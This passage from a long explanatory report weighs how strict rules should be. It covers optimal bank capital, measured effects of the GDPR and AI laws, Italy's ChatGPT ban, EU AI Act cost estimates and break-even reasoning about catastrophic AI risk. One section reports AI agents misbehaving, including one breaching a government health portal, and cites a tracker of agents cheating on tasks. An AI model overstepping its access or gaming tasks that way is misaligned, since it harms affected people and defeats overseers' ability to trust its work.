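| 18% | 0.13% | −0.23 | 0.94 | 2.88 |
| 20% | 0.06% | −0.41 | 0.77 | 2.74 |

Net benefit rises and then falls in all three columns, forming an inverted U with a nearly flat top. If a crisis costs half a year's GDP, any requirement from 12 to 16 per cent gives a net benefit within 0.08 per cent of GDP of the maximum.

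Larger errors matter more, and setting the requirement too low loses more than setting it too high. In the same column, a requirement of 8 per cent, six points below the best row, loses 1.15 per cent of GDP a year, while a requirement of 20 per cent, six points above it, loses 0.38 per cent. This is because each step down from the best row doubles the chance of a crisis, while each step up adds the same modest cost.

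Bank of England staff also estimated that losses grow sharply once capital requirements fall below the optimal range, and faster still if the authorities cannot close a failing bank in an orderly way. They valued the extra capital that British banks must now hold, compared with before the 2008 crisis, at about £15 billion of GDP a year, or more than £500 per household.

### Temporary and permanent damage

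The peak in the example moves from about 11 per cent to nearly 16 per cent as the cost of a crisis rises from 20 to 100 per cent of a year's GDP. Either cost can describe the same crisis, depending on how fully output recovers. If output falls 5 per cent below its previous path for four years and then recovers completely, the crisis has cost 20 per cent of a year's GDP.

If output never returns to its old path, the country loses 5 per cent of GDP every year. These future losses are worth 100 per cent of a year's GDP today if discounted at 5 per cent a year, and 200 per cent if discounted at 2.5 per cent. The lower rate raises the best requirement to between 17 and 18 per cent. Two economists who agree about everything that happened in those four years could recommend requirements almost seven percentage points apart because they use different discount rates.

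Recent research that the Bank reviewed found that losses after crises are long-lasting, and some studies still detected them decades later. This favours the higher estimates. But measuring a permanent loss means guessing how the economy would have grown without the crisis. If an unsustainable boom preceded the crisis, projecting the boom's growth rate forward overstates the damage.

### The range of published estimates

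The Basel Committee published the first official estimate in 2010 and found considerable room to tighten capital requirements before costs exceeded benefits. Miles and colleagues went further, concluding that banks should use much more equity funding than they had been, and more than the new Basel standards would require. *Optimal capital ratios for banks in the euro area* largely followed their method and extended it to individual countries.

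*Measuring the macroeconomic costs and benefits of higher UK bank capital requirements* (Brooke, Bush and colleagues, 2015) contains the calculation behind the Bank of England's rules. It puts the optimum at 10 to 14 per cent for Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' funds plus some other instruments that absorb losses. Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish (2017) used a comparable approach at the US Federal Reserve and got 13 to 26 per cent. Their range is wide because it is uncertain how much a crisis costs and how much extra capital reduces output.

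In 2025 the Bank reviewed the evidence again and found 14 newer studies that estimated the optimal level of capital. The table compares some of them with the 2015 calculation. Among the newer studies, Fender and Lewrick studied the Basel Committee's member countries, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis studied the United States, and Almenberg and colleagues studied Sweden. The Bank converted the figures to common equity, the strictest definition of capital, which makes them about 1.5 percentage points lower than the Tier 1 figures.

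| Study | Area | Best ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Fender and Lewrick | Basel Committee members | 9–11% |
| Brooke and colleagues | United Kingdom | 8.5–12.5% |
| Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish | United States | 11.5–24.5% |
| *Optimal capital ratios for banks in the euro area* | Euro area | 16–31% |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis | United States | 22% |
| Almenberg and colleagues | Sweden | 25–60% |

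The highest estimates come from studies that found crises to be very expensive. Fender and Lewrick also estimated high crisis costs but arrived at 9 to 11 per cent, partly because they estimated that capital was expensive too.

The results also depend on the type of model. Five of the studies simulate a whole economy and find its best long-run state, and none recommends more than 16 per cent. The Bank warned that such models may handle crises badly, because they usually describe small movements around a normal state and underestimate how often extreme shocks occur. Capital requirements based on these models are therefore likely to give too little protection against the crises they are meant to guard against.

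One judgement about policy outweighs most of these differences. After 2008 many governments set up resolution regimes, which are legal procedures for winding up a failing bank without a panic or a public bailout. In 2015 the Bank judged that a credible regime would make crises rarer and less costly, and so lower the best level of capital by about 5 percentage points, or £95 billion for the major British banks. That reduction is larger than the width of its 10 to 14 per cent range, and the regime was not yet fully in place at the time.

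### How the Bank of England reached 13 per cent

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee chose 11 per cent in 2015, near the bottom of its range. It added 2.5 points for risks that the weights miss, such as the losses on long-term bonds that brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, and half a point for a buffer that it can release in a downturn. This gave a benchmark of 14 per cent for the banking system.

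In December 2025 the committee cut the benchmark to 13 per cent, although it still estimated the optimum at 10 to 14 per cent. It attributed the cut to better measurement of risk under new international rules due in January 2027, and to some large banks becoming less important to the financial system. The evidence on costs and benefits did not clearly support a lower figure. The gap between the returns that shareholders and lenders expect seems to have narrowed, which makes capital cheaper and by itself raises the optimum. British households and companies had less debt, but risks abroad had grown. All 14 newer studies gave an optimum consistent with the Bank's benchmark or above it.

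The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (July 2026) kept the capital benchmark at 13 per cent after objections from both sides. Some respondents said the benchmark was near the bottom of the published range and should not fall while economic risks were rising. They also doubted its allowance for resolution, since some authorities had recently rescued banks by other means. Others argued that banks had come through the pandemic and the energy shock well enough to need less capital, and that high requirements had pushed lending towards less supervised firms. The Bank had found no evidence that banks were restricting loans to protect their capital, so it expected any benefit from lower requirements to come mainly through slightly cheaper borrowing.

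Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports proposals from late November that would lower requirements for major banks by about half a percentage point in normal times, along with a warning that going much lower would endanger stability. Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the wider reforms could support £175 billion of extra lending. Banks may instead pay the freed capital to their shareholders, who received £9.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

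The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day, said that the risk of several financial weaknesses causing trouble at once had increased, partly because investors are financing AI in complex and circular ways. In the standard calculation, a higher chance of a crisis raises the value of capital. The Bank answers that the benchmark is for normal conditions and that it can raise the releasable buffer when risks build up.

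### Setting a rule while the estimates disagree

Published estimates of the optimal capital requirement differ by a factor of more than two, even though economists can study many past crises. Yet every estimate in the Bank's review is at least twice the pre-2008 international minimum for Tier 1 capital, which was 4 per cent. The evidence therefore shows that the old rules were far too lax, but it does not establish whether common equity should be 10 per cent or 20.

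A regulator who has to choose despite this uncertainty should base the requirement on the average cost of a crisis, not take the middle of the estimated best requirements. In the invented example, suppose that a crisis is equally likely to cost 20 or 200 per cent of a year's GDP. The best requirements in the two cases are about 11 and 17.6 per cent, with a midpoint of 14.3. The average cost is 110 per cent of GDP, for which the best requirement is almost 16 per cent. The severe case counts for more because most of the expected loss comes from it.

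A rule that tightens only when danger is visible would avoid some of this cost, and the releasable buffer works this way. The Bank cut it to zero after the Brexit referendum in 2016 and again in the pandemic in 2020 to encourage banks to keep lending. Raising it in time is harder. The Bank estimated that the buffer would have needed to be 3.5 to 5 per cent by 2007, but many of its warning indicators had shown nothing unusual until 2004 or later, and an increase normally takes a year to come into force. In 2019 the committee therefore doubled the buffer it expects in ordinary times, from 1 to 2 per cent, so that banks would have less capital to raise quickly if the next warning comes late.

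## Data-protection and AI laws: what has been measured

Nobody has figures for AI regulation comparable to those central banks use to estimate the best capital requirement for banks. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured whether stricter AI rules make AI systems safer, and only a few have measured how such rules affect innovation. The closest evidence comes from the GDPR and from Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT in 2023, and it covers the drawbacks of those measures much more thoroughly than their benefits.

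### Studies of AI rules

Tomić and Dragičević came closest to a direct test. They counted European patent applications in core AI techniques, such as neural networks, and compared 2021 with the average for 2016–20. Filings from the EU grew by 98 per cent, more than those from the United States (79 per cent) but slightly less than those from the rest of the world (102 per cent).

The main difficulty is timing. Tomić and Dragičević chose 2021 because the European Commission proposed the AI Act that year, but the act became law in 2024 and its first bans took effect in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Their single year of later data therefore comes before any firm had to comply with the act. At most, it shows that news of a coming law did not put inventors off.

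They also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted average of other countries whose patenting had matched the EU's before 2021. Half the weight went to the United States, and the rest to Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. AI's share of the EU's patents ended up 3.8 percentage points above the synthetic figure. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the exercise for 11 other countries as if each had proposed the law. The EU ranked seventh of the 12, so the gap is not evidence of an effect. The same method put the EU's share of privacy patents 4.6 points below the synthetic figure after the GDPR. That result ranked third of 12, which is also too weak to establish an effect.

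Their data include a measure of stringency, an OECD index of product market regulation, for 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. It explains about 2 per cent of the gap between European and American research spending as a share of GDP, and the true figure could be zero. The index scores barriers to competition, so it provides little evidence about AI safety rules.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores AI rules, and one of its scales runs from rigid and hindering innovation to highly flexible and encouraging it. A researcher could not use that scale to test whether strict rules hinder innovation, because the scale already defines rigid rules as hindering it. The framework also grades what the rules contain, not what happens after a government adopts them.

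One experiment, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), looked at both sides of the question. It surveyed more than a thousand American managers and showed a random selection of them information about proposed AI regulation. Those managers rated safety, privacy, bias and transparency as more important than the others did, but they intended to adopt less AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff and buying AI software. These are stated intentions from three years before ChatGPT appeared, and a manager who worries more about safety does not necessarily run a safer system.

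Yoon and colleagues found that countries under the GDPR produced fewer AI patents than other countries after the EU announced the law. The Bay Area Council's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, a summary by a Californian business group, puts the shortfall at 10.8 per cent. The effect was weaker in countries with more individualistic cultures and stronger in those where people dislike uncertainty. The shortfall seems to conflict with the rapid growth that Tomić and Dragičević found, but the two studies start from different dates and use different comparison countries.

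### The GDPR and mobile apps

The GDPR restricts how firms use personal data, gives people rights to see and delete it, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a firm's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and had fallen about 32 per cent by the end of 2018. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 per cent after the law took effect in May 2018.

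Whether this harmed users depends on which apps were lost. The apps that left had only about 3 per cent of total usage, so their loss hardly mattered. The apps that developers never launched could matter much more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so many of the apps never launched would have been popular. The law would have stopped only the failures if developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed.

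Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumer surplus would eventually fall by 32 per cent if developers cannot predict at all which apps will succeed. If developers have a little foresight, which fits the data on successful apps better, the estimated loss is 17.5 per cent.

These estimates assume the GDPR caused the changes, but there is no good comparison group to confirm it. The law covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, and developers outside Europe seem to have reacted too. In the year after it took effect, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 per cent of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India.

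Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation for the decline in apps on Google's store. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that developers had not updated for recent versions of Android, its first cleanup on that scale. The decline began in late March 2018, when almost 117,000 apps disappeared in one day, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, and it had been losing them at a similar rate before.

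Janßen and colleagues pointed out that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave in the quarter when the GDPR took effect, and that the apps that left had received few updates. Both patterns fit a response to the GDPR, but Google was also removing outdated apps and apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy, which would have produced the same patterns. The exit of a third of all apps is therefore poor evidence of the GDPR's effect.

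The fall in new apps is better evidence, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up could not have affected. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's demands and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had given up developing apps. The GDPR probably discouraged new apps, but the size of the effect is unknown because there was no comparison group.

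### Putting a price on privacy

Janßen and colleagues also tried to estimate what users gained, which most research on the GDPR does not attempt. They first looked for signs that people preferred apps that asked for less personal data, but found that people preferred apps that asked for more, perhaps because those apps also do more.

They then borrowed estimates from earlier research, which put the cost of each privacy-sensitive permission at between $0.25 and $2.50 per user per year. After the GDPR, the average app requested 1.32 such permissions instead of 1.42. For someone with 45 apps, the gain is

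45 × 0.10 × $0.25 to $2.50 = $1.13 to $11.25 a year

Against this, they estimated a loss of $28.74 per user per year from having fewer apps.

The loss looks clearly larger than the privacy gain, but the comparison depends on uncertain estimates. With the 17.5 per cent estimate, the loss is about $16. Janßen and colleagues also had little confidence in the dollar value of the apps, because most apps are free and prices are a poor guide to what they are worth to users. If the true value were a third of their estimate, a loss of $28.74 would fall to $9.58, within the range for the privacy gain.

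The estimated gain could be far too low. Counting permissions measures how much data an app asks for, but not whether the company secures the data, sells it or deletes it on request, the practices the GDPR was mainly supposed to change. To find the optimal strictness of privacy law, a regulator would need a value for changes in those practices, which this calculation omits.

### The GDPR and venture investment

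Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021) used difference-in-differences to compare investment deals for new technology companies in the EU with deals elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month in the EU relative to the United States. The fall was about 31 per cent for companies that relied heavily on data and 34 per cent for early-stage deals.

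A relative fall in European deals could also come from growth in American ones. If American deals had grown by 35 per cent while European ones stayed level, the gap would still be about 26 per cent. The researchers found a similar gap between Europe and the rest of the world, so an American boom alone probably does not explain it. The effect was also larger for data-heavy companies, which suggests that the GDPR was responsible.

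A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain why investors withdrew. It separates them by where they were based. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 per cent. Deals by EU investors fell by 13 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The probability that American and European investors would share a deal rose by about 37 per cent, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led.

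If compliance costs had simply made European start-ups less profitable, American and European investors should have withdrawn about equally. American investors withdrew more, which suggests that they found it harder to judge from a distance whether a start-up complied with a new and vague law, and so relied on local partners. This supports the argument by Vinals Musquera and Brennen that uncertainty about rules holds innovation back more than strictness does. If they are right, clearer guidance might have recovered some of the lost investment without weakening the law. The data end in 2019, when courts had barely begun to interpret the GDPR, so they cannot show whether investors came back once its meaning was clearer.

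Neither study measures privacy, so a start-up that lost its funding because it planned to sell medical records without consent counts as the same loss as one that was developing a better calendar. Investment is also a less direct measure of social value than patents or apps, since most start-ups fail.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting personal data to train it. The ban ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The ban was sudden and applied to one country, so it is unusually good for isolating the effect of a rule.

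The best-known finding about Italy's ChatGPT ban is that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported this after comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The figure covers only software releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of releasing something on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 per cent. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly.

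Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that study with a larger one covering over 36,000 programmers. It compares Italy with Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after. Overall output did not change significantly. Programmers with newer GitHub accounts became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from an average of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Programmers with older accounts closed fewer reported problems.

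| Study | Programmers | Main measure | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 version | Over 8,000, in three countries | Software releases | About −50% for two days, among those with an affiliation |
| 2024 version | Over 36,000, in four countries | Any productive activity | No significant change overall; a rise for newer accounts |

The ban may have helped beginners because ChatGPT often gave them wrong code in 2023, or because it distracted them. Either way, the result is weak evidence about the effects of a ban today, when the models are far better and programmers rely on them much more. The ban also did not cut off all access to AI help. Other AI coding tools remained available, and searches for software that hides a user's location jumped.

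Investors seem to have thought the ban more costly. Shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7 per cent less than similar European shares during the ban, according to Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023), which is based on *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms.

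A month without ChatGPT cannot by itself explain a fall of 8.7 per cent. If a company is worth 15 years of profits, losing all its profit for a month would reduce its value by only about 0.6 per cent. Either investors expected longer restrictions or something else must have lowered these share prices at the same time.

None of this research estimates the value of what the ban achieved. The Italian authority wanted OpenAI to change how it handled personal data, and any changes could also have benefited ChatGPT's users outside Italy. Like Germany's nuclear closures, the ban was too extreme to show how strict an ordinary rule should be.

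### What the EU AI Act might cost

The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act date from 2021, before anyone had to comply. They cover "high-risk" systems, the category that faces the act's strictest requirements, which includes software that screens job applicants or helps run power grids.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that, for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 and outside checks another €3,000–7,500, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost in total. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) gave much higher figures. It estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent, and that a small firm with one high-risk system might pay up to €400,000.

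Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, disputed this reading of it in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The study's highest estimate of the added cost, about 17 per cent, applied only to high-risk systems at firms that did none of the required work already. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. If high-risk systems account for a tenth of investment, a 17 per cent cost on them is 1.7 per cent of all AI investment, less than a tenth of the reduction that the Center for Data Innovation claimed. Most of the €400,000 was for building a quality-management system from nothing, and many firms in regulated industries already have one.

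The critics of the larger estimate have the better argument about the arithmetic. But both sides were predicting costs under a draft that later changed and that had no detailed rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

The Center for Data Innovation is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation of technology and has since argued that the EU AI Act mainly burdens American firms. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, notes that of 12 developers whose models have probably passed the act's threshold for the most powerful systems, seven are American and one is European. Fines can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and expected about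 $13 billion a year from AI, so the largest possible fine, nearly $20 billion, would exceed its expected annual AI revenue.

This is an advocate's case, and it gives only the largest possible penalty. The 7 per cent ceiling applies to practices the act bans, such as social scoring, while the ceiling for most other violations is 3 per cent. Nagrath does not estimate the chance of a fine, the cost of compliance or the value of any harm the act prevents. American firms will bear most of the costs largely because they have most of the European market, and they also receive most of its revenue.

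*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues the opposite, but it does not measure the effects of regulation either. Its evidence on AI includes a game-theoretic model in which minimal regulation never gives consumers the best outcome, but that finding depends on the model's assumptions about how firms and governments behave.

### The law in December 2026

Few binding rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are old enough for anyone to study their effects. The table lists the main laws and proposals in the EU and the United States.

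| Law or proposal | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025 | Developers document their models and summarise their training data, with extra duties for the most powerful models |
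| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Developers manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | A federal regulator evaluates models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for harm that their models do to third parties |

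The EU had planned to start the duties for high-risk AI systems in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three American proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They rely on different tools, which makes them hard to rank by stringency. The MONITOR Act would use premarket review, as the FDA does for drugs. The SAFE AI Act would rely partly on liability and let the government demand limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

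The federal government opposes the state laws. Vinals Musquera and Brennen describe an executive order from late 2025 that set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that had them. Developers may therefore have held back from investing in compliance, and that alone could lead a study of SB 53's first year to find little effect.

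### Possible natural experiments

Researchers might be able to use the differences between these laws to compare similar firms or products under different rules. This would be hard with the American state laws, because each large developer sells the same models in every state. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and New York will give them three, but a company that has to meet New York's deadline will probably report to California just as fast. There is also no group of similar American developers outside both laws. Janßen and colleagues had the same problem with the GDPR.

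A size threshold offers a better comparison in principle. The EU places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so researchers could compare developers just above and just below that line, which Tomić and Dragičević did not attempt. Calel and Dechezleprêtre used a similar threshold to study the EU's carbon market, but they had thousands of regulated firms, while a study of AI developers would have about a dozen. The threshold also separates more capable models from less capable ones, which probably differ in how dangerous they are regardless of the law.

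The EU's postponement may be more useful, because the high-risk category includes many ordinary firms and familiar harms. One example is software that screens job applicants. Researchers can send a program pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and count how often it treats the two differently. Doing this in the EU and in Britain, before and after the duties begin, would measure one kind of harm directly, with Britain as the comparison group. Researchers could also track how many employers stop using the software. The duties are a year or more away, so there is time to collect data first. However, firms that prepared for the original deadline might have already improved their software, which would make the law's effect look too small.

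Existing comparisons of this kind focus on AI use. For example, a student thesis by Ion uses difference-in-differences to compare AI adoption by businesses in France and Britain. Adoption is a poor guide to welfare, since firms can adopt harmful systems as readily as useful ones.

Researchers could also study AI releases the way Wardell studied new drugs. Tomić and Dragičević mention that Meta and Apple have blamed EU rules in connection with the release of AI models and features in Europe. Researchers could record how much later each product reached Europe than the United States, then compare reported problems in both places. They would need a reliable count of problems and would have to allow for companies that delay a release to put pressure on regulators.

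### Incident counts and behaviour tests

OpenAI has published more about its own failures than most companies have been required to. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October the company had described 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in one case an agent breached an Australian government health-insurance portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September.

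These 19 cases are useful for learning how agents fail, but they don't show how often, which depends on how many tasks OpenAI's agents did. The count also depends on how closely the company watches its agents and which cases it chooses to publish. A developer that has published no cases may have safer models or may not be looking for failures. Doctors' voluntary reports missed most of the deaths from Vioxx, and AI incidents could be just as easy to miss.

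Such a count can even rise because a law is working. In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents seriously misbehave 100 times a month and its monitoring catches 10 per cent of cases. A new law then requires better monitoring, which catches 50 per cent, and the developer fixes some of the faults it finds.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour per month | 100 | 60 |
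| Share that monitoring catches | 10% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 30 |

If misbehaviour fell by 40 per cent after an AI law took effect but reports tripled, a difference-in-differences study of reported incidents would wrongly suggest that the law had made AI more dangerous. Heavy fines for incidents could cause the opposite error by discouraging companies from looking for them, so that reports fall even if misbehaviour does not.

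Standard tests avoid these problems because researchers can give every model the same tasks and count every failure. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that uses such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), in early December. Among other things, it measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent.

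Regulation is unlikely to explain the large differences between models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, although Google faces the same laws for both. How developers train each model evidently matters far more at present than the differences between the laws they face. The tracker is also too new to show a trend. Gray Swan or others could partly fix this by running the same scenarios on older models that are still available, to build a record from before the laws took effect.

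Even if cheating fell, it would still be hard to estimate how much harm fell as a result. An agent that cheats on a programming task may do no damage, and one that behaves well in 25 scenarios may fail badly in an untested situation. Developers could also train their models to pass these particular scenarios, especially if a law rewarded good scores.

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem and use precursor events to link small failures to disasters. Developers have begun to send incident reports to California under SB 53, and the state's emergency-services office is due to publish anonymous summaries from 2027. To use these reports in the same way, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents had performed and have a way to estimate how likely each incident was to have led to something worse. Nuclear engineers had detailed models of how a reactor fails, but nobody has an equivalent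 for AI.

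## Setting AI rules for catastrophes that have not been observed

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Some people take this as evidence that the risk is small, while others reply that the dangerous systems are still to come. Simple statistics can show how much evidence the absence of a catastrophe provides, and economists have developed several ways to choose a rule when it provides little.

### What a clean record can show

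Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and uses are independent. The chance of no failures in n uses is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, we can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 uses without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million uses without a failure.

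For a national or global catastrophe, the natural unit is a year, and there have been few years to observe. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Four years without an AI catastrophe exclude, at the same level of confidence, only a yearly risk above 53 per cent. (The exact formula gives this figure, since the 3/n shortcut works badly when n is small.)

The calculation also assumes that every use tests the same system. A model that knows too little biology to help anyone make a pathogen will never have helped, but that record is not evidence about a successor that knows enough. The uses are probably not independent either, because every copy of a model shares the same flaws. A million ordinary conversations may never include the one kind of request that would make every copy fail.

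### The break-even rule

A regulator who does not know the probability of a catastrophe can still ask how much a measure would have to reduce it to be worthwhile. The measure is worth its cost if

fall in probability × loss from the catastrophe > cost of the measure

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

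Few measures would remove the whole risk. The table shows how much a measure is worth per person, depending on the size of the risk and the share of it the measure removes.

| Risk of death from AI | Measure removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 | $100 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

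The values range from $10 to $500,000. People could not actually pay the highest ones, because the $10 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks.

Suppose a testing regime would cost the United States $10 billion a year for ten years, or about $300 per person in total. It would break even if it lowered each person's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. The regime would need to remove about 0.3 per cent of the risk if the risk is 1 per cent, and 30 per cent of it if the risk is 0.01 per cent.

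Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, while other experts dismiss the risk. These are opinions about an unprecedented event. How well AI rules work is just as uncertain, since nobody seems to have measured it for any of them.

Jones also estimated how much a country should spend on reducing the risk from AI. In the baseline case, there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years. Over ten million runs with randomly varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because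 the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

The break-even rule does not support these percentages. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of income but to count ten years of spending as one year. If all ten years are counted, even the first dollar spent in the baseline case returns about 40 cents.

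Jones makes a modest allowance for future people, which triples the benefit to about $100,000. That is still less than the full programme would cost.

This error, if it is one, undermines the recommendation to spend a large share of GDP but not the argument for cheap measures. A measure that costs $300 per person and cuts a risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent is worth more than three times its cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

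### How much risk faster growth could justify

A strict rule would also deprive people of some of the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in a draft of *The A.I. Dilemma*, which was published the following year, asked how much risk of extinction those benefits could justify. In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. Jones described the risk figures as "completely made up", but the example shows how the decision works.

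In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1 per cent risk of death from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. Another year of AI also brings growth of 10 per cent, so it is worth having. As people get richer, they value staying alive more and extra consumption less. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

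The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. At 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that even infinite income would add only a limited amount.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
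|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk were 2 per cent a year, each year of AI would cost 12 per cent of consumption and add 10 per cent, so the best choice in all three cases would be not to start.

In a second version of the model, where the whole risk comes at once, a society with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. If medical progress from AI also halved the yearly death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 per cent. Longer lives keep their value as people get richer, so they can offset a risk of death far better than extra consumption can.

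Both versions treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledged that many people would disagree and that delaying AI might be even better if safety research could reduce the risk in the meantime.

### When the worst cases dominate

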